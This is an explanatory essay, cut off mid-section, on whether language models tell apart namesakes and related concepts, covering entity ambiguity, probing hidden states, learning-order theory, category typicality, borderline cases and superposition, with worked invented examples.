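# Whether language models know when two concepts in their training data are different

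## What it means for a model to know that two things differ

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities from written text, where different people, places and ideas often share a name and one person or place often has several. Someone who sees the name Michael Jordan in an article on machine learning will usually work out that it means the Berkeley computer scientist, not the basketball player. Whether a language model does the same depends partly on its answers and partly on the numbers inside it, and a model can distinguish the two men in one but not the other.

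An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or work that a name can refer to. Different entities that share a name are namesakes. Conflation means treating two different entities or concepts as one, so that facts about one are attached to the other. For example, a biography of the computer scientist Michael Jordan that includes the basketball player's six championships conflates the two men.

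### From text to numbers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes likely, and the model produces the rest of the answer the same way, one token at a time.

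In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model plays this guessing game over billions of tokens or more. After each guess, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the correct token more probable. The model picks up facts about Darwin, which nobody enters directly, because they help it guess. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as requests paired with good responses, or pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the better one.

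Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The token "Jordan" starts from the same list wherever it occurs. A series of calculation stages, called layers, then revises the list based on the preceding tokens, and the revised list at a given layer is the hidden state. So the hidden state for "Jordan" will differ between a sentence that starts by mentioning the Chicago Bulls and one that starts by mentioning Bayesian statistics. These models process text from left to right, so a clue that comes after the name cannot change the hidden state at the name.

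A list of numbers also marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a way of moving through that space (raise the third number a little, lower the fortieth). A feature is a property or concept that the network represents, usually as such a direction. Networks appear to pack in more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition, and researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to pull the features apart again. To measure how nearly two lists a and b point the same way, researchers use cosine similarity:

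cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

The last tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test what information they contain. Researchers could, for example, collect a thousand hidden states for "Jordan", label each with the man it refers to, train a probe on half of them and see how often it labels the other half correctly. A high score would show that the information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues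 (2026) also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

### Shared names, multiple names and unclear borders

The two Jordans illustrate the case of one name for several entities. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, call this ambiguity and measure it by entropy. If a name refers to entity i in a proportion pᵢ of its uses, its ambiguity is

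H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

"Oxford" scores high because writers use it about as often for the university as for the city. With natural logarithms, a name split evenly between two entities scores 0.69, and a name that means the same entity 99 times in 100 scores about 0.06. A model may still confuse the two entities when the score is low, because it could ignore the rarer one and make only slightly worse predictions.

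The reverse problem is that one entity can have several names. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" denote the same team, and the Basque basketball club Saski Baskonia also appears as "Taugrés". Sakata and colleagues call this variability. For each pair of an entity's names, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and divide by the length of the longer name, then average over the pairs. "Obama" and "Barack Obama" are seven edits apart and the longer name has twelve characters, which gives 0.58. "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" are much further apart, and a reader couldn't tell from the spelling that they name the same club.

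When an organisation has two names, a model may wrongly treat them as belonging to two organisations, associating a founding date with one name and failing to produce it for the other. In a small experiment with Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, Sakata and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences about where organisations have their headquarters and when they began, swapping in the different names of each organisation. The most common completion accounted for an average of 71 percent of outputs for 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar, compared with 39 percent for 20 whose names were very dissimilar.

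When the boundary between neighbouring concepts is unclear, fine-tuning can also reward a wrong account of it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a fine-tuning dataset in which a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes count as fruit. One candidate response is just "Yes". The other professes ignorance and then asserts that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". The dataset marks the second response as better, although Jurafsky and Martin point out that it is false.

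The two Jordans are distinct, so a model should separate them completely. It is less obvious that a model should do the same with concepts. Sakata and colleagues concede that overlap can be useful when, for instance, painters, musicians and novelists all fall under "artist", since the overlap may reflect what they have in common. People also disagree about where some concepts end and others begin. A model that treats a borderline case as borderline has not conflated anything, so for concepts "knowing the difference" has to mean something like handling the clear cases correctly and recognising the unclear ones as unclear.

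### Strings without identifiers

A library catalogue or a database can avoid most of these problems by giving each entity a number. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) does this in a database of facts extracted from a language model, where the Bavarian capital Munich is E21335 and the 2005 film *Munich* is E854833. Ordinary prose has no such numbers, so the model receives the same token or tokens for "Munich" in an article about the city and in a review of the film. Some names are shared by far more entities; the same database has 309 separate entities named "Faculty of Law". The model also receives no signal that "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" are the same place.

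Without identifiers, a model has to use context to tell whether two names refer to the same thing. According to the distributional hypothesis, a theory from the 1950s that Jurafsky and Martin use to explain how word prediction can teach meaning, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who has read about hard decisions and hard climbs, and then reads about a difficult decision and a difficult climb, can infer that "difficult" means something like "hard". The same inference could link two names for one rugby team. It could also separate two people who share a name if they appear in different contexts, as a basketball player and a computer scientist mostly do. But two cellists with the same name appear in mostly similar contexts, so the inference that correctly links synonyms also pushes towards treating the cellists as one person.

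Next-token prediction also trains a model to tell namesakes apart only indirectly. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token, so conflating two people with the same name raises the loss only where the next token depends on which of them the text is about.

Sakata and colleagues found that the hidden states of five language models largely sort mentions by entity, even when the names are ambiguous. Hu and colleagues' conclusion that language models "natively possess no representation of entities" therefore seems too strong as a description of the trained network, though it is right about the training data. Because the data doesn't identify which entity each mention refers to, a model has to use context to distinguish entities, and how well it does so will vary from one pair to the next.

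### Separation, use and report

Sakata and colleagues call their own use of the word "know" loose and anthropomorphizing. The word becomes more precise if it is split into three tests that a model can pass or fail separately.

- **Separation:** the model's hidden states differ according to which entity or concept the text concerns, in a way that a probe or a similar measurement can pick up.
- **Use:** the model's answers reflect the difference, so that a question about the computer scientist gets the computer scientist's facts.
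- **Report:** when the text leaves open which one is meant, the model's output makes that plain, for example by asking, by giving both answers, or by abstention, which means declining to answer.

There is decent evidence that models can hold more information internally than their answers show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. The score for external knowledge ranks answers using only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while the score for internal knowledge uses a probe on the hidden states. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions about topics such as spouses and record labels, the internal score was on average 40 percent higher in relative terms. In 9 percent of the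 questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

The size of the gap deserves some caution. It ranged from 14 percent for a Llama model to 57 percent for a Gemma model, and all three models tested are small by current standards. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers. The external measures had no such help, so part of the gap may come from the probe. Their questions also cover facts in general and don't focus on namesakes.

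In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that denote both a company and something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Amazon. They first confirmed that each model could describe both, by asking about "fruit Apple" and "company Apple". This shows that the model has facts about each, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of hidden states. Then they asked for a property that only one of the two can have, such as a founding year or a top speed, and counted whether the reply concerned the right one. In one error, a model asked for the gender of Amazon replied that Amazon is a company and has none. Without a hint about the type of thing, the models chose correctly 80 percent of the time. Naming the type raised this to about 90 percent, and the remaining errors are surprising because the prompt had already said which thing was meant.

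Sedova and colleagues also asked the six models directly whether each of the 49 names could mean anything else. Only Llama-3 confirmed this for every name, even though all six models had just described both meanings on request. The other five failed to report some second meanings, even in this very easy setting.

Whether a test of report is fair depends on what the model has learned. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. The world ambiguity of the question is the number of correct answers it has, here two. The model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a given model can produce with more than negligible probability. A model that leaves out the 1967 answer has failed to report only if it is familiar with both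 films. If it has learned only about the 2016 film, the omission reflects a gap in its knowledge.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that such failures were common in the ten models they tested. They used 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, the models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. The 60 to 80 percent figure somewhat overstates the models' ability to detect ambiguity, since many of them also labelled clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the relevant result here is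 the gap between how the models judged questions and how they answered them.

An invented case shows how a model could pass the test of separation and fail the other two. Suppose two women are called Marta Oldenkamp. One is a glaciologist born in Utrecht who appears often in the training text, and the other is a cellist born in Ghent who appears rarely. Suppose the model's hidden state at the name has two numbers. The first records that the name is Marta Oldenkamp, and the second is positive after talk of glaciers and negative after talk of music. The glaciologist's hidden state is (10, 1) and the cellist's is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they point almost the same way. Yet a probe that uses only the sign of the second number tells them apart every time.

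Later layers turn the hidden state into a score for each birthplace, and the higher score wins. Because the glaciologist dominates the training text, let the score for Utrecht be the first number plus half the second, and the score for Ghent 0.8 times the first number minus half the second:

| What the text has established | Hidden state | Utrecht | Ghent | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is the glaciologist | (10, 1) | 10.5 | 7.5 | Utrecht |
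| She is the cellist | (10, −1) | 9.5 | 8.5 | Utrecht (wrong) |
| Nothing beyond the name | (10, 0) | 10 | 8 | Utrecht (no query) |

The difference between the women narrows the margin in the scores from 3 points to 1 but never changes the winner, so the model fails the test of use. In the bottom row the second number is zero, which is the information needed to see that the question is open. No part of this model uses that zero to ask which Marta Oldenkamp the user means, so it also fails the test of report. Tripling the weight on the second number would correct the cellist's row, with Ghent ahead by 9.5 to 8.5, but the model would still answer the bare question with Utrecht.

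## How training teaches broad distinctions before fine ones

In the invented case of the two Marta Oldenkamps, the hidden state held a large number for what the women share and a small one for what separates them. Training tends to produce this kind of imbalance, and to produce the large number first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explained why in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, using a network simple enough to analyse exactly. They were studying how children learn to tell animals from plants before birds from fish, but their explanation rests on the statistics of the examples, which are all a language model has to learn from.

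### Strong patterns first

The network learns which properties go with which items. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output gives a score for each property, such as "can fly". One table of weights turns the input into a hidden layer, which corresponds to a language model's hidden state, and a second table turns the hidden layer into the scores. The network is called linear because it only multiplies by weights and adds, and deep because it has two tables of weights. Training starts with tiny random weights and adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the squared error.

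What the network learns first depends on how often each property goes with each item in the training data. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits a table of these associations into a sum of patterns:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v places every item on an axis, and u gives the properties that go with each end. The singular value s measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one pattern separates the animals from the plants, and weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

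Saxe and colleagues showed that the deep network learns each pattern on its own schedule. The pattern's strength in the network stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and levels off at s, which takes a time of

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Here τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the pattern's initial strength. Logarithms change slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. In data with a family-tree structure, broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones, so the network learns the broad ones earlier.

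This result requires depth. With a single table of weights, the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), without the division by s, so all the distinctions emerge at about the same time.

### Two cellists

Suppose the network has to learn about two cellists with different names who come up equally often. They share nine properties, such as playing the cello and touring with an orchestra, but one comes from Ghent and the other from Bruges. Apart from a constant factor, the table is:

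| Property | Cellist A | Cellist B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine shared properties | 1 | 1 |
| Comes from Ghent | 1 | 0 |
| Comes from Bruges | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying either cellist's column by itself, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 10. Doing the same with the two cellists' columns gives 9. The pattern that treats the cellists alike therefore has strength √(10 + 9) = √19, or about 4.4, and the pattern that distinguishes them has strength √(10 − 9) = 1. Ignoring the logarithm, the difference takes about 4.4 times as long to learn as what they share. Including it lowers the ratio to about 3.6 if both patterns start at a strength of 0.001.

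Between those two times, the network conflates the cellists:

| What the network has learned | Shared properties | Own city | Other's city | Cosine similarity of the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared pattern | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The difference as well | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |

The model gives each cellist half a point for Ghent and half for Bruges, and a probe on its hidden layer could not distinguish the cellists.

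Adding more shared properties does not delay the moment when they separate. With 99 in common, the shared pattern has strength √199, or about 14, but the difference still has strength 1 and takes as long as before. The conflation lasts longer only because it starts sooner. More distinguishing properties do help: with four each, the difference has strength 2 and the network learns it in roughly half the time. (The example makes the cellists equally frequent, which leaves out the effects of fame.)

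Learning can temporarily make a particular answer worse. In Saxe and colleagues' four-item example, the score for "a salmon can fly" rises while the network learns what animals have in common, then falls once the network separates birds from fish. This temporary error is a side effect of reducing total error as quickly as possible. Saxe and colleagues compare it with children's belief that worms have bones.

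Some distinctions are too weak to learn at all. For separate categories buried in random noise, the theory gives a threshold:

C = SNR × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)), where p is how often a category's features occur in its members and q is how often features occur otherwise. If C is 1 or less, the network never learns the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, the network can learn a category of 40 items and 40 features, which has a C of about 1.3, but not one of 30 items and 30 features, which has a C of about 0.7.

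### From the simple network to language models

The theory does not model how transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, use context to revise hidden states. It also assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and that training minimizes squared error, which is not the loss that language models train on. The most serious limitation for namesakes is that the theory gives every item its own input. Namesakes share one, so a language model has to learn that there are two items before it can learn how they differ.

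*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) closes part of this gap by deriving the same 1/s timing for next-token prediction, though only with squared error and a model that can freely choose each context's vector. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is…". It had separated animals from plants by 20 passes through the data, but learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) finds that the time depends on 1/s² instead for a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. The stages then come in the same order but further apart, so the 4.4 in the cellists' case isn't a reliable forecast for a real model.

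The theory also depends on broad distinctions being strong patterns in ordinary text, and there is good evidence that they often are. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into categories and subcategories, tend to appear near each other in text. They proved that when this holds in a regular tree, the strongest patterns separate the largest branches and weaker patterns separate the smaller branches within them. The vectors that the finished Gemma 2B model uses to score output tokens show a similar arrangement. But the result doesn't show when the model learned each distinction, and the analysis leaves out ambiguous words.

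The most direct test of whether models learn broad distinctions before fine ones was done on a very small scale. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 tiny transformers on an artificial language with categories nested inside categories. The core of each sentence always ended with one of 40 words, divided into two groups of 20, each made up of two sets of 10. The earlier words determined which set of 10 could follow. On average, the models learned to favour the right 40 words first, then the right 20, then the right 10. In one example from step 15,000, a model's top 40 predictions were exactly the right 40 words, but some that had never followed that prompt in training ranked above others that had.

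In a separate run that tracked the words' vectors, the three levels had emerged by about steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000. The order also held in six languages with the categories rearranged. But these models had one layer and only four numbers per word, which may exaggerate the delay because they leave so little room for fine distinctions. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) finds a similar sequence in a puzzle about potions, where transformers narrow down the possible outcomes before they learn the exact one.

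Evidence from models trained on natural language is less clear. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied probes to saved versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, to see when 35 categories of words became detectable during training. All 35 became detectable between steps 128 and 1,000, including 19 at step 256. In the larger Pythia-1B, the range was 128 to 2,000. This fits the steep transitions the theory describes, but the categories became detectable so close together that their timing provides little evidence about whether broad ones come before fine ones.

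Two studies seem to find the opposite order. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), features from early in training mostly detect word endings and irregular plurals, while later ones increasingly detect named entities and grammatical functions. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study a model trained on English and Japanese, and concluded that the model learns individual tokens first and abstract concepts later.

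The conflict may come from the word "broad". In the theory, models learn a pattern early if it accounts for a lot of the training data, however concrete the pattern is. An ending like "-ists" helps predict what follows in a great many sentences, so it could be a strong pattern even though linguists would call it low-level. The order of learning would then follow the statistics of the text, and a taxonomy would predict it only roughly. This reading makes the theory harder to refute, unless someone measures how strong the patterns in real text are and checks whether models learn the stronger ones first. Wang and colleagues go too far in saying they are certain that models cannot start by assembling word pieces into words, because their tiny models never had word pieces.

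### Typical members and doubtful ones

Typicality is how good an example of a category something is, whereas graded membership is the idea that belonging to a category can itself be a matter of degree. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is plainly a bird. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s collected typicality ratings for hundreds of items. Membership is less clear in other cases, and people may disagree about whether a sticking plaster is clothing. A model could therefore reproduce typicality well and still draw a sharp line around every category, or treat membership as graded but reproduce typicality poorly.

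Saxe and colleagues' network learns how typical each item is without separate training for it. An item's position on the bird–fish axis depends on how many of the relevant properties it has, so the most typical birds end up closest to the bird end. If language models learned in the same way, their representations should also reflect typicality.

Early language models were poor at categories in general. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a test of about 24,000 questions covering 393 concepts. One task was to pick, from 21 candidates, the entity most similar in kind to a given one. For the football club Inter Milan, the right answer was another club, Pohang Steelers. The tempting wrong answer was the city of Milan, which appears alongside Inter Milan far more often than Pohang Steelers does. The best of the six main models scored 28 percent even after fine-tuning, compared with 80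 percent for people and 5 percent for guessing. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the error still illustrates that words that appear together need not name the same kind of thing.

More recent models do much better on the broad outlines. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, and collected the vectors that more than 40 models assign to them. They clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The models scored about 0.45 with their initial vectors, before any context, and about 0.55 with those from their best layer. Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60,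 matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The starting vectors alone therefore contain a good deal of category structure. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, likewise found that these vectors form groups for personal names, places and numbers, and that the places are grouped further by country.

Shani and colleagues also examined 57 versions of one model, OLMo-7B, saved during training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. This is consistent with the model learning broad distinctions early, but it doesn't show that the later gains came from finer ones.

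The models did badly on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with human typicality ratings. With the starting vectors, most models of the kind used in chatbots had correlations below 0.15, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best matched the human ratings even less well. The researchers conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

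I think this is too generous about boundaries and perhaps too harsh about internal structure.

Clustering puts every item into exactly one group, so it cannot show whether a boundary is sharp or gradual, and a score of 0.55 leaves much disagreement about where items go. The similarity between two words without context is also a crude measure of typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested typicality in Italian using the probabilities models assign to text. The models identified the more typical of two items more reliably when the gap in typicality was larger, so their outputs reflect at least some differences in degree of typicality.

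Results also improve when the model works from a description instead of a single word, which might be ambiguous ("bat", for example). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching word. It was right 80 percent of the time after one worked example and 89 percent after 24. They also compared the model's internal representations of the descriptions with human similarity ratings for a standard set of word pairs. The correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

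In a harder test, picking the odd one out of three objects, the representations predicted people's choices 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. People had made those choices from pictures, which the model was never given. Similarity differs from typicality, so the 0.78 doesn't contradict Shani and colleagues, but it does suggest that vectors for isolated words understate what a model represents about a concept.

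### Borderline cases

None of these results shows how models treat borderline cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, where a concept's meaning is clear but its boundary is fuzzy. When a rubric requires a model to label a borderline case, the label doesn't show that the case was borderline. A fair test therefore has to measure the probability the model assigns to each possible label.

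The entropy formula used earlier for ambiguous names can also test whether models recognise borderline cases. If people split 60 to 40 on whether something belongs to a category, the entropy of their answers is 0.67. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent has an entropy close to zero, so its probabilities don't reflect the disagreement. If models recognised borderline cases, their entropy would be higher where people disagree more.

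Language models' uncertainty about the emotion in a text only weakly tracks how much people disagree about it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the entropy of the models' label distribution with that of the human one for each text. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for four models with no training on the task, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.47 for RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned for it. The four models' distributions also moved further from the human ones as human disagreement increased. All four are small or low-cost, and stronger models might do better.

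*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that several measures of a model's uncertainty, including entropy over the answer choices, correlate strongly with how much groups of people disagree on multiple-choice questions. The two results may differ because of the task, the models or how uncertainty was measured, so it is too early to say whether models in general register borderline cases.

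Disagreement between models is a more reliable sign of a hard case. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, the three researchers and crowd workers labelled the texts using the same written rules. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clearer rules increased agreement among the researchers and between the researchers and the models.

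Models can disagree about a text even when none of them is unsure. For example, seven may be certain that it qualifies while six are certain that it doesn't. Nakamura and colleagues' proposal to send such texts to human reviewers works whether or not the individual models are unsure, but someone who consults only one model won't see the disagreement.

The wording of a question can also change where a model draws the line between concepts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asks models whether particular items fall under categories in insurance policies, such as "accessory" in a policy on vehicle damage. It tests whether their answers stay the same when the question is rephrased and whether they match the judgments of ordinary speakers, and concludes that large-scale pretraining does not prepare models for this task. Answers that change with the phrasing are a poor guide to where the boundary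 lies, even if the model gives each one confidently.

The clearest sharp boundary found inside models so far is between numerals with different numbers of digits. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined six models and found that their hidden states change more between 9 and 10, or 99 and 100, than the distance between the numbers would predict. The number of digits really does change at these points, so this isn't evidence that models impose sharp edges on vague concepts like "clothing". But a model can have an internal boundary without being able to describe it. The Gemma and Qwen models could report which side of the boundary a number was on, while the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not, even though their hidden states shifted at the same place.

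## How similar concepts share directions inside a network

A model's hidden states contain perhaps a few thousand numbers but have to represent far more features than that, including the distinctions the model has learned. Superposition makes this possible by letting features overlap. This overlap may cause a model to confuse two similar things, depending on which features overlap and how later layers use them.

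### Why rare features can share a direction

The standard account comes from a toy model that Anthropic (2022) published. The model takes a list x of feature values, most of them zero, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The vector h represents a hidden state and is the sum of the directions of the active features. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts W and the offsets in b to make x̂ as close to x as possible, and the offsets are usually negative.

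Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write out the formula for a single feature:

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds its value times its overlap with feature i to the interference. Directions at right angles would produce no interference, but a space with m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other.

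*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. The first feature gets the direction +1 and the second gets −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. When only the first is active, h is 1. The decoder then correctly returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because the ReLU turns the second feature's computed value of −1 into 0. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is 0, the same value as when neither is active.

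If two features share a dimension and each is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead used the whole dimension for the first feature and always output zero for the second, the error would be p. For features that are active 1 percent of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a 50-fold difference. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and by a larger factor as the features become rarer.

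Without the ReLU, no decoder can recover more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Most probes are linear, so they could score badly on a feature that the model's own nonlinear later layers recover almost perfectly. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to separate two concepts.

Sharing can also destroy information permanently. Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one where none are active.

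In larger spaces the overlaps can be much smaller. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must have a cosine, positive or negative, of at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the interference between two features is only 0.03. A small negative offset removes interference of this size, though it shrinks real signals by the same amount. Interference from ten active features could still add up to 0.3 if it all has the same sign, so the number of features active at once limits how many features a network can fit into a given number of dimensions.

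On this account, interference is just noise, so a network should keep the overlap between features small, especially when they often occur together. The directions for "cellist" and "orchestra", for example, should be nearly perpendicular.

### Why related features sit together

Researchers have found that related features cluster in trained language models and that the months of the year form a circle. Prieto and colleagues argue that the 2022 account is incomplete because it mostly assumes uncorrelated features, while words in real text are heavily correlated.

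The researchers kept the toy model and changed the data. Each of about 1.6 million training samples recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and the network had to rebuild that record from a much shorter list of numbers. With 200 numbers in the list, similar words formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, brought them back.

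The clusters form because interference from a related word can be helpful. "December" often appears with "Christmas", so when both are present the overlap between them strengthens the signal for "Christmas". Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the word's own signal be 0.5, its overlap with "December" and with "carol" 0.3 each, and its offset −0.3:

| Words present | Before the ReLU | Output for "Christmas" |
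|---|---|---|
| "Christmas" | 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Christmas", "December", "carol" | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "December" | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 |
| "December", "carol" | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, most of the signal comes from the related words. In the third, the offset prevents a false positive. The last row shows the drawback of this arrangement, since a text about carols in December that never mentions Christmas produces a stronger signal for Christmas than the word alone does.

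Words connected to the Beatles showed a similar pattern in the trained network. The reconstruction of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames accounted for more than half of the variance in ordinary samples, but almost none when a word appeared alone. In 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

Weight decay encourages similar concepts to share directions because sharing requires smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A network that relies on correlations can store only the strongest patterns in the data, and its squared weights add up to roughly the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second total is about a tenth of the first.

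These patterns are closely related to the ones that Saxe and colleagues' network learned first. This kind of compression loses differences too weak to be among the strongest patterns, so it would be more likely to lose the difference between the two cellists from Ghent and Bruges than the difference between animals and plants.

Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while recovering another 4,073 required the nonlinearity. Enlarging the network also reduces the sharing, but sooner for some concepts than for others. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged theirs, the directions for the months moved to right angles with one another while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in order.

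The Beatles result suggests how a network could come to confuse a lesser-known person with a similar one. If the signal for one cellist comes mostly from words like "orchestra" and "concerto", a text about another cellist will produce most of the same signal. Prieto and colleagues didn't test this, and their setup couldn't test namesakes, because both Michael Jordans would share the single entry for "Jordan". Their network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting the next word. The experiment is good evidence that correlated features can benefit from overlap, but weaker evidence about how much of the overlap in a language model arises this way.

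### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. The resulting interference is incidental when the features are unrelated and share space only because they rarely occur together, as with marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural when the shared space reflects a real relationship, as with the days of the week, where Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday.

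They illustrate the structural kind with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. A tool that returned five separate directions would miss this grouping. The matrix WWᵀ preserves the grouping because it stretches the plane by a factor of 1.5 and the line by a factor of 2, regardless of the order of the features.

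The overlap between two similar people mostly reflects what they have in common, so a network could not remove all of it without losing the fact that both women are cellists. The overlap also tends to produce plausible errors. Most readers would notice abstract algebra in a paragraph about plankton, but few would notice the wrong Belgian city in a cellist's biography. The overlap may also be one reason editing a fact can damage related facts.

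Even interference between seemingly unrelated features may not be arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise* looked for such interference in two small models and used the patterns they shared to design interventions. These shifted the predictions of larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, in predictable ways. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the same patterns in different models, so some of these features probably have a connection that researchers haven't spotted.

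### When overlap causes errors

A large overlap does not by itself prove conflation. Suppose concepts A and B have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, and A is active while B is inactive. The hidden state also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction.

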